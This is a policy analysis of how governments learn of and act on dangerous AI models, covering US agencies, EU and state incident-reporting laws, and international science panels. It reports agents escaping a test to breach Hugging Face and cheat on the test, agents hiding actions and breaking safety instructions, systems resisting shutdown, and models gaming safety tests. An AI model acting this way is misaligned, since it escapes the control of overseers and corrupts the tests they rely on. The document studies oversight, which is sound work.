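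This informal power let the NSA act quickly, without waiting for a statute or a court, and let the companies discuss the weaknesses without revealing them to attackers. That was probably the best approach available for a few secret findings about encryption. But an informal request lacks the usual protections of a legal order. Outsiders cannot check whether the evidence justified it or whether every company complied, and a company that disagrees has no decision to appeal.

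One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, argued that restrictions would fail because foreign companies would do the research instead. This objection is strong against a permanent ban but weaker against a short pause, which could give defenders time to replace vulnerable encryption. Clearances would also cause problems for American companies, which employ many foreign experts. The second source said that some foreign cryptographers could even lose access to their own work if it were classified.

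The same method may not work for other dangers. Altman called encryption something of a special case because of the government's strong interest in it. The NSA understood the threat and had reason to fear it. If the center warned that a model was manipulating its users or hiding its abilities from testers, it is much less clear which agency would make the call, or whether a company would stop a profitable product in response.

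### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The FTC does have legal powers, and it used them on AI companies in 2026. CBS News reported in October that the agency had confirmed subpoenaing Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation it began that summer (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

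A company can decline a request from the center, but if it refuses such a demand, the FTC can ask a federal court to order it to comply. A company that defies the court risks being held in contempt. The FTC can therefore obtain internal emails or test results that a developer would not volunteer.

But the FTC has to use a law that Congress wrote for other purposes, which lets it act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Deception is easier to apply to AI safety than unfairness. If a developer tells customers that it tests its models in isolation, and its staff know that the test machines are connected to the internet, the FTC could argue that the company misled its customers. Even the voluntary White House accord might give the FTC grounds to act, because a company that publicly promises a safety measure and does not carry it out may be deceiving its customers.

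Unfairness is harder to show. The FTC has to prove that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. Because likely injury is enough, the agency does not always have to wait for harm. But a model that escapes from a laboratory may injure another company or damage national security without deceiving or injuring the developer's own customers. The investigation also came after the summer's incidents, and the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of the general ban. It more often obtains an order about future conduct and can seek fines if the company breaks it.

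The investigation could still change how companies behave, since Anthropic has warned that it might lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. But it does not create a warning channel, because the FTC has no duty to open a case when the center finds a dangerous model, and the center's agreements do not make a test result evidence of a consumer protection offence.

| Federal body | What it has done | Legal force | Timing |
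|---|---|---|---|
| The center | Tested models and published some results | Agreements with developers | Before and after release |
| NSA | Reportedly asked companies to pause research and slowed some models | None made public | Before release |
| FTC | Demanded documents and testimony | Consumer protection law, which courts can enforce | After the incidents |

### The Schatz-Warner bill and the case for a safety board

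In September 2026 two Democratic senators, Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Mark Warner of Virginia, proposed a bill to create an AI Safety Board. Schatz told Grube that he wants Congress to make safety rules before something "horrifying" happens (*Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*, 2026).

Other senators were negotiating a bill with some similar provisions. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on 14 September that negotiators wanted to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws, possibly including the incident-reporting laws in California and New York. On 6 December, VandeHei still described the companies as policing themselves.

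The best argument for a board is that it would be responsible for warnings on any subject. The companies knew to take a problem with encryption to the NSA. A board could also receive warnings when it is less obvious which agency to tell, and follow them up if another agency did nothing. It could also explain its decisions in public, which the NSA is unlikely to do.

In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot impose them. If it sends a recommendation to the transportation secretary, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. A separate regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, can ground aircraft. If Congress gave an AI board only the safety board's powers, a developer could ignore its reports. Someone would also need the power to stop a release, with penalties large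 enough to deter even a rich company.

A coalition of campaign groups made a broader case for compulsory powers in a letter to Senate leaders, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published on 16 September. The coalition argued that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents. Outsiders discovered several of the summer's incidents before the developers disclosed them, which supports this claim. The coalition also argued that voluntary transparency lets companies decide how much to disclose, and it called for binding government standards and independent audits of every advanced model.

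Opponents can reply that a board would slow down American companies while their Chinese rivals kept working. That worry is reasonable for a rule that requires permission for every release, but weaker for a board that can stop a model only on serious evidence of danger, especially if the board must decide quickly. VandeHei's account suggests that the government already delays some models in secret. A company might prefer a published standard and a deadline to an unexplained phone call from the NSA.

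Staffing would be harder to solve. Few people can judge whether a model could break encryption or help make a weapon, and AI companies pay them far more than the government does. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models thoroughly. A new board would have to compete with the NSA and the center for the same people, or rely on those two bodies for its evidence. The board could probably make good decisions with a fairly small staff if the center did the testing, but the center would need more than $10 million a year.

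A board might also be less independent than its supporters hope. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, although Congress had designed the commission to be independent. A president who disliked a warning could try to dismiss members of an AI board too. Congress could make such dismissals less useful by requiring the board to publish its decisions and the center to publish its test results, so that others would know about the danger even if the president replaced the board's members.

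In their letter, the campaign groups warn that Congress might create a weak federal board and cancel stronger state rules as part of the bargain. They want federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Developers would understandably prefer one set of rules to fifty. If Congress agrees with the developers, it should at least ensure, before removing the states' power to act, that the federal board can demand incident reports and stop a dangerous release.

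## Developers' legal duty to report incidents

The company that builds an AI model usually sees a danger from it before any government does. The EU and California require developers to report some of these dangers, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. But almost all these duties apply only after harm has occurred. If hackers stole a model's weights but had not yet hurt anyone with them, neither California nor New York would require the developer to report the theft. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice would, although a reluctant company could use its wording to dispute that obligation.

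### Why developers' reports matter

Suppose a chatbot gives a user working instructions for a nerve agent. The developer has a record of the conversation, and its staff or monitoring software may notice it. The police don't know about it until the user releases the nerve agent, and even then they may not learn that a chatbot helped. The developer may never find out what the user did. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry" and point out that developers, who see most hazards first, have the least incentive to report them. A report could drive away customers, delay a launch or lead to a fine.

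The early signs of an incident are often scattered, and companies may also lose or overwrite them before they hear of the incident itself, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal. The European Commission therefore wants developers to keep records continuously. It has also said that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. The law firm is unsure whether this will hold in practice, and companies have some reason to worry, since the Commission both receives the reports and imposes the fines.

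Developers do not see every incident, however. Hugging Face detected the intruder in its systems before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. Gomez and colleagues describe a series of Russian influence campaigns that intelligence work, journalism and media audits uncovered, and they conclude that even pooling every developer's data would not have revealed the pattern. California sensibly lets members of the public report incidents too, through the same *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page on the Cal OES website that developers use.

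### The EU's two reporting duties

The AI Act has one duty for high-risk AI systems, such as software that helps doctors make a diagnosis, and another for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Both concern "serious incidents". Article 3(49) defines these as incidents or malfunctions of an AI system that directly or indirectly lead to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
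- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this definition, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority (the national product safety regulator) in the country where it occurred. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system probably played a part, and normally within 15 days. The authority must then take "appropriate measures" within seven days, according to the rule reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73*. Under the EU's general product rules, these measures can include withdrawing or recalling a product that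 presents a serious risk. The authority therefore has a duty to act, the highest of the four levels, although it still judges how serious the risk is.

*Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the reporting duty's start date, but A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the July amendments delayed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems. Providers may therefore have little to report under Article 73 for some time.

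For the most capable general-purpose models, Article 55 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. It must do so "without undue delay", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, which leaves the number of days open. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) fills this gap with four deadlines for an initial report:

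| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of model weights out of secure storage | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

A company has twice as long to report a death as a hacking attack, presumably because an attack can keep spreading while officials wait, and because it takes time to establish whether a model contributed to a death. In all of these cases, the deadline starts once the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved.

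The initial report covers the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. Unlike the scientific panel's alerts, it must also include any recommendations the company has for the authorities. Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. A final report with a root cause analysis is due within 60 days of the resolution. A company does not have to report a near miss, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, on its own. Near misses appear in these reports only if they form a pattern connected to a real incident.

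The Code is optional (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). A provider that has not signed it must still report under Article 55, but can dispute how many days count as undue delay. The maximum fine for violating this duty is the same as for other breaches by model providers.

Neither Article 55 nor the Code specifies what the AI Office must do with a developer's report. The Office can use its enforcement powers or do nothing. An alert from the scientific panel starts a two-week deadline for a decision, but a developer's report does not, even if the developer's model has shut down a power grid.

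### California and New York

California's California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. This is ten times the amount of computing at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the response to earthquakes and wildfires. The law recognises four kinds:

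- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

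Deception is the only type of incident that developers must report before anyone is harmed. They would therefore have to report an escape like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach, which injured nobody, only if it met the test for deception.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

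The developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But the 24-hour deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, and every kind except deception requires harm to have occurred. If thieves were about to use a stolen model in an attack, the deadline might not apply until they had injured someone.

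The Office of Emergency Services must review each report from a developer. It may pass the report to the governor, the Legislature or the federal government, but SB 53 gives it no power to make the developer fix or withdraw anything. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office must give the Legislature and the governor an annual summary without the companies' names.

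California's penalties are small relative to the size of the companies that face them. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, and only if the developer had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents but face no fine under this law if they don't. The imaginary developer with a turnover of €20 billion, which could be fined €600 million in the EU, would risk up to $1 million per violation in California.

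SB 53 is better than the EU's rules in that its reporting duty applies whether or not a model has been released. Developers are asked on the reporting form whether the incident involved internal use, and large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. A company therefore cannot avoid reporting an escaped model by arguing that the model was still in testing, as it might under the AI Act.

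New York's RAISE Act copies California's four kinds of incident almost word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the office must review them and consider sending them to the attorney general. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones and, as in California, applies only to large developers.

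The legislature had originally approved a much stronger bill. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the theft or escape of weights counted as an incident if it provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no such harm had occurred. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes the compromise that followed. ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* contains nearly the same clause on stolen weights. California's legislature approved that bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The final laws in both states omit the clause.

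| Duty | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Maximum penalty | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems to national regulators | Normally 15 days | Depends on national law | Take appropriate measures within seven days |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk to the AI Office | No undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Nothing specified |
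| SB 53 | Frontier developers to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | $1 million per violation | Review the report |
| RAISE Act | Frontier developers to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | $1 million, then $3 million | Review the report and consider telling the attorney general |

### A stress test of escalation rules

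Gomez and colleagues wanted to know whether rules of this kind catch the incidents they are meant to catch. They collected 27 possible considerations from AI laws, incident databases and fields such as public health and finance, and reduced them to eight criteria. An assessor applies these in order:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Does an existing law exclude the subject, as many exclude military uses?
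3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leave secure storage, or did the developer lose control of it? If so, the incident goes straight to the highest level, even without confirmed harm.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, the assessor treats them as a group.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and was it at least "severe", the fourth of five levels?
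6. Does containing the incident require international coordination?
7. Does permanent damage in one country have effects in others?
8. If the incident was a near miss, did it reveal a weakness that affects other systems or countries?

The paper then works through ten incidents to determine at which step each would escalate and on what evidence. It also varies the details, such as the number of countries affected, to test when the result changes.

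| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised deepfakes of people without their consent | Escalate |
| Researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert |
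| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot with no confirmed use of AI | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded campaigns of AI-generated fake news | Escalate |
| A Russian-linked network of more than 280 websites planted disinformation in chatbots' training data | Escalate |

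The framework worked best on sudden, serious events in which AI played an obvious part, such as the espionage campaign. It also worked well on the Moltbook case, in which researchers obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens in less than three minutes. The actual harm was fairly small, but the near-miss criterion still produced an alert.

The school shooting case is more troubling. The framework excludes it because AI was only a possible means of detecting the attack, not a cause of it. This is consistent with the criteria, but if the allegation is true, a company saw a danger and told nobody, which is what a reporting duty is meant to prevent.

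The authors conclude from the difficult cases that escalation depends on three layers: data, definitions and triggers. With psychological harm from chatbots, for example, the developer holds the conversations, so an outside authority lacks the data to notice a change. Even with the data, the authority would need a definition of the harm and a way to score it before it could set a trigger, such as a certain rise in the number of people affected. A legislature that writes the trigger first may create a rule that nobody can apply.

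### Four ways to miss an incident

Gomez and colleagues identify four patterns that cause rules to miss incidents. The most important is requiring harm before a report is due, even when the danger is already visible. The World Health Organization's first-case rule for smallpox, SARS and new forms of human influenza avoids this. For AI, Gomez and colleagues find that only SB 53's deception clause applies without confirmed harm, apart from a partial exception for fundamental rights in the AI Act.

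This is broadly right but needs two corrections. The paper counts the theft of model weights as an incident under SB 53 if it leads to death, injury or property damage. That definition comes from the law's chapter on whistleblowers, reproduced in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*. The duty to report uses a narrower definition that leaves out property damage, so the gap is wider than the paper suggests. If criminals used stolen weights to empty bank accounts but injured nobody, the developer would generally have nothing to report unless the losses passed $1 billion. The paper also omits the EU Code's five-day deadline for reporting the copying of model weights, which applies even if no separate harm results.

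Assessing each incident alone can also miss damage that comes from many small ones. Grok users produced about 6,700 deepfakes an hour at the peak. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a single image might score only 2 or 3 out of 5 for severity, while millions together would reach 4 or 5. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures and cyberattacks in finance, requires firms to add up related incidents with the same root cause. SB 53 has no such rule, and its definition of catastrophic risk refers to "a single incident". The EU Code lets a company put several similar serious incidents in one report, but it does not treat many minor incidents together as a serious one.

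Some thresholds are also hard to apply. A developer cannot easily tell from its data whether its system has breached a fundamental rights obligation, or when harm to someone's health becomes "serious". SB 53's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are much clearer, but so high that they exclude a lot of real harm, such as a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm. DORA has lower thresholds that firms can measure, including 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours of disruption, and losses above €100,000.

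The criticism of SB 53 is somewhat overstated, because the two large figures appear only in the definition of catastrophic risk. A single bodily injury is enough to require a report if it results from stolen model weights or a loss of control. But the paper's example is still not covered, because psychological harm is not normally bodily injury.

The last pattern is harm that never becomes a distinct event. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. An Anthropic study of 1.5 million conversations found a severe potential for disempowerment in fewer than one in 1,000, but the rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Such problems have no obvious start or end, so always counting them as incidents would trigger constant reports, but nobody would report them if they were excluded.

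Gomez and colleagues propose copying banks, which track fraud losses against a normal level and escalate when the losses exceed a set tolerance. AI companies would need to agree on categories of harm, measure them continuously, and report unusual increases. This is a good idea because a doubling in the rate of a harm is informative even if nobody can prove that a chatbot caused any particular case. But it will take time, because there are few recorded incidents from which to calculate a normal level, and the companies hold most of the other data. If each company set its own baseline, it could choose one that made its numbers look good.

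### How much the study can show

Ten incidents are too few to estimate how often real laws miss dangers, and the authors chose them. They were also testing their own framework, which makes it easier to find its special features useful. They acknowledge that other assessors might judge the cases differently, and suggest exercises with outside participants.

Some of the results are questionable. The framework escalated the deepfakes and the psychological harm because the combined damage was severe, but the paper reports that neither case reached level 4 in any category on the authors' numerical scale. These findings seem to contradict each other. The framework escalated the espionage campaign immediately, although it involved neither a weapon of mass destruction nor stolen weights, so the authors presumably counted it as a loss of control. The two Russian cases share an entry in the AI Incident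 Database, a public collection of such cases, so they are probably not independent evidence.

The test also differed from the legal duties because "escalate" means that an incident needs international coordination, which is a much higher bar than telling a national authority. The paper does not count how many of the ten incidents a company would have had to report under the AI Act or SB 53. Its criticism of those laws is based mainly on reading their texts, and is convincing where the texts support it, particularly on the requirement of harm.

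### One theft under three laws

Suppose on Monday 1 February 2027 a large developer discovers that hackers have copied the weights of its best model. The model exceeds both computing thresholds, is on sale in the EU and operates in New York. Nobody knows who the hackers are, and there is no sign they have used the model. But they can run it on their own computers and try to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot switch off their copy.

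| Law | Must the developer report the theft? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | Nobody has died or suffered bodily injury |
| RAISE Act | No | The definition is the same |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Almost certainly not | It covers high-risk systems and requires a harmful result |
| AI Act, Article 55, if the developer signed the Code | Probably, by Saturday 6 February | The Code sets a five-day deadline for copied weights |
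| AI Act, Article 55, if it did not sign | Uncertain | It depends on whether the theft is a "serious incident" |

Even a signatory could argue that it has nothing to report. Under the Code's glossary, the AI Act's definitions prevail over the Code's own wording, and Article 3(49) requires one of the four harmful results. The theft might count as serious harm to property, since the developer has lost exclusive control of a very valuable asset. But the definition also refers to an incident of an "AI system", which does not obviously describe hackers copying a file. The Code's own deadline applies when a model's "involvement" led to the breach, which fits a model that copies itself better than a stolen one.

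The signatory probably must report the theft. The glossary defines exfiltration to include copying by an "unauthorised actor", which is clearly meant to cover theft, and the five-day deadline would make little sense if the company could wait for harm to occur. A company that did not sign has a stronger case for not reporting. If the hackers had taken an unreleased model, that company could also rely on the exemption for research and testing.

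Under both states' laws, the developer would probably have to report it if the model had deceived its monitors and copied itself out, provided the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer would not have to report a spy's theft of the same weights. Its duty to report might begin months later, if somebody used the stolen weights to injure a person and the developer found out.

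An employee could report a danger sooner, but SB 53 does not require it. The law protects staff responsible for handling these risks if they go to the attorney general or a federal authority with reasonable cause to believe that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

Gomez and colleagues clearly want the theft escalated at once, because their third criterion lists it. But read literally, their framework would discard it at the first step, which checks for AI as a cause, since hackers can steal weights without help from AI. They could fix this by checking for the most urgent dangers first.

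New York's new office may be able to require developers to report stolen weights without a new vote by the legislature. The final version of the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026) lets the office write rules and consider additional reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency. The office could borrow wording from the legislature's original bill, but a developer might object that the legislature deliberately removed that wording.

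## The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel

Two international groups of scientists assess the evidence on AI and present it to governments. The International AI Safety Report has come out about once a year since January 2025, and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first findings in July 2026. Neither group makes recommendations, and no government has to reply to them. The UN's climate panel works under a similar rule but has had far more effect, largely because its reports inform a treaty process, while the AI reports mostly inform meetings.

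### Who writes the Safety Report

The governments at the Bletchley Park summit asked for a shared evidence base on advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio has chaired the resulting International AI Safety Report from the start. His team published an interim version for the Seoul summit in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. AI was changing too fast for a yearly report, so the team added two shorter updates in October and November 2025. The second edition came out on 3 February 2026 and, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), was to inform India's AI Impact Summit later that month.

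More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. They had full control over the text, although many others commented on drafts, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose models the report assesses. Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel, which gives only technical feedback. Bengio and colleagues say that 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated a member of the panel. The 29 countries include China but not the United States, although most of the leading developers are American. AISI runs the secretariat with Mila, an AI institute in Montreal.

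Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations. Their stated aim is to support informed policymaking by summarising the science, which leaves the choice of policy to governments. Avoiding recommendations also makes agreement easier, because experts nominated by China, the EU and Saudi Arabia can agree on what a test found but would struggle to agree on a law. If they also had to negotiate recommendations, some might try to weaken any finding that supported a policy their government disliked.

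### What the 2026 edition warned of

In the 2026 edition's most useful warning, Bengio and colleagues found that models had become more likely to recognise safety tests and exploit loopholes in them. A model could therefore have a dangerous ability that its testers miss. This is a problem for AISI, the American center and the EU's AI Office, which all depend on such tests. Events supported the warning five months later, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on a test.

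The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. Failing to rule out a danger does not show that it exists, and the International AI Safety Report adds that it remains hard to assess how far practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, still stop people. Still, it is significant that the companies themselves thought the risk high enough to justify extra safeguards.

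The International AI Safety Report warned about hacking, citing a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in a set of real software. It said that criminals and groups linked to governments were already using general-purpose AI in their attacks, but that it was unclear whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. AISI's Zero Energy result of 1 December 2026 was more alarming than the competition result.

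The summary was more reassuring about loss of control, concluding that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks", although they were improving in relevant areas. The Hugging Face breach does not quite disprove this, because Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation with no clear path to regaining it, and OpenAI did stop its agents. But a minister who read the summary in February could reasonably have decided that the problem could wait. The summary used evidence published before December 2025, so it was already two months out of date at launch.

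The 2026 edition also discusses the "evidence dilemma" of how to act on incomplete evidence. A government that acts too early may lock in ineffective or harmful rules, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to a serious danger. The edition does not specify how much evidence is enough, and could hardly do so under its own rule. One partial solution is the "if-then" commitment, in which a company sets a trigger for its own response. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most such measures were still voluntary.

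### What governments did with it

The two ministers who wrote forewords to the 2026 edition welcomed it without promising to do anything about its findings. Britain's Kanishka Narayan called it an "essential tool" for policymakers but mentioned none of its warnings. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, acknowledged that risk management frameworks around the world were "still immature". He then turned to fair access to data and computing power, a higher priority for many poorer countries.

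Officials discussed the findings at a session on 20 February. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) lists Singapore's minister Josephine Teo and Adam Beaumont, then AISI's director, among the speakers. Bengio told them that agents which work for long periods, hold passwords and talk to one another were reducing human oversight. Nobody at the session had to reply formally or explain what their government would do about agents.

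Citations of the Safety Report are easier to find than evidence that it changed a decision. After California's Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he asked a group of experts for advice on regulating advanced models. Their June 2025 report cited the Safety Report's first edition, and the opening findings of SB 53, the incident-reporting law Newsom signed that September, refer to the experts' work. This links the Safety Report indirectly to a law, but California's legislature had already approved the stricter SB 1047 before the first full edition came out, so legislators clearly did not need the Safety Report to persuade them that AI was dangerous.

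The EU also adopted its AI Act before the report's first full edition was published. The report may have had more influence on the Code of Practice, because Bengio chaired one of the working groups that drafted it. Any such influence is hard to measure, since nobody can know what Bengio would have argued if he had not chaired the report.

### The UN panel

The idea of a UN panel came from a group of UN experts who, in September 2024, proposed a scientific body on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) (The Star, *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn*, 2024). The General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325.

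The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members, who come from all regions and serve in a personal capacity. The first co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize-winning journalist from the Philippines. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) describes the mandate as annual reports on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military, plus shorter "thematic briefs" on new issues. The reports must be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive". UN staff provide the secretariat but do not direct the scientific work, and the panel does not need UN approval for its findings.

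The panel's work informs the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum for governments and others. The United Nations presented the panel's preliminary report to the press shortly before the first Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegates therefore had only a few days to read the report, which covers topics from agriculture to child safety.

The panel's most relevant finding here, quoted by Rudaw, was that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". The panel also found that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told governments not to wait, adding, "We can no longer say we did not know," according to Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026). Such a report removes ignorance as an excuse but does not oblige governments to act.

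### The brief on the Hugging Face breach

The panel published its first thematic brief, which covers the Hugging Face breach, on 21 September. This was 26 days after OpenAI published its full account of the breach, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version" so that world leaders could have it during their annual week of meetings in New York.

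The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had no power to demand documents. Its paper *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* draws on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an independent investigation by the nonprofit evaluator METR, and wider research. The panel would have had much less to assess if OpenAI had not published a detailed account.

Bengio said that researchers had long identified three conditions that together could lead to loss of control: an AI has a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), it is able to pursue that goal, and its environment allows it to. He said all three had now occurred together in a real system.

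The panel's simple lesson was that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are not keeping up with what models can do. Better security would help a lot with that. Its more worrying lesson was that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. If so, a safeguard that works today may fail once an agent understands it well enough to plan around it. The panel therefore concluded that stopping this incident is "no assurance" that people can reliably control agents, particularly more capable ones.

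The brief also makes a strong case for sharing information, because AI failures can cross borders and no single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every new pattern. For example, Australia's prime minister disclosed two days later that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

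The panel declined to predict a severe loss of control or to estimate its likelihood or timing, but added that this uncertainty is not evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. Both points seem right, because an invented probability would be worse than none, and people often treat "we don't know" as "probably not". Still, the panel's position would give little help to a finance minister deciding whether to spend a billion dollars on prevention.

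Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel misread the case by treating a company's failure of oversight as a technical mystery. In their view, the agents did what anyone should expect from a system with a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weak rules. They object to phrases that suggest agents have motives, such as a description of agents "willingly" giving up a reward for the good of the group. They would rather governments held companies liable, which does not require accepting a disputed theory about catastrophe.

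The critics' warning about emphasis is fair, but they set up too sharp a choice. A company can be at fault for releasing a dangerous agent into a badly secured test, and the agent's training can still have made it dangerous. The panel's first lesson was that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity, which is a criticism of the company. The brief also discusses liability, although it notes that courts would struggle to establish causation and reasonable care, and that some losses could be too large for one firm to pay. Making OpenAI pay would give it a reason to be careful, but its engineers would still have to find out whether the next safeguard will work.

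### How states responded

On 23 September, two days after the brief, the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reports that France convened it. Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face spoke. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the council that badly managed AI could be a risk to "humanity as a whole", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

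The governments then disagreed, mostly along familiar lines:

| Country | Position at the Security Council |
|---|---|
| France | The international community must regulate AI, as it did the atom |
| United Kingdom | It will put control of AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global standards |
| United States | Worries about control do not justify a pause or new global governance |
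| China | AI should be a shared asset, and companies should submit to public oversight |
| Liberia | The Council should not wait for a disaster before it acts |

ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quotes the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreeing with the technology executives that governments could not leave prevention to them. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused unnamed powers of seeking "digital hegemony". China is open to international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), but its speech did not commit to a particular form.

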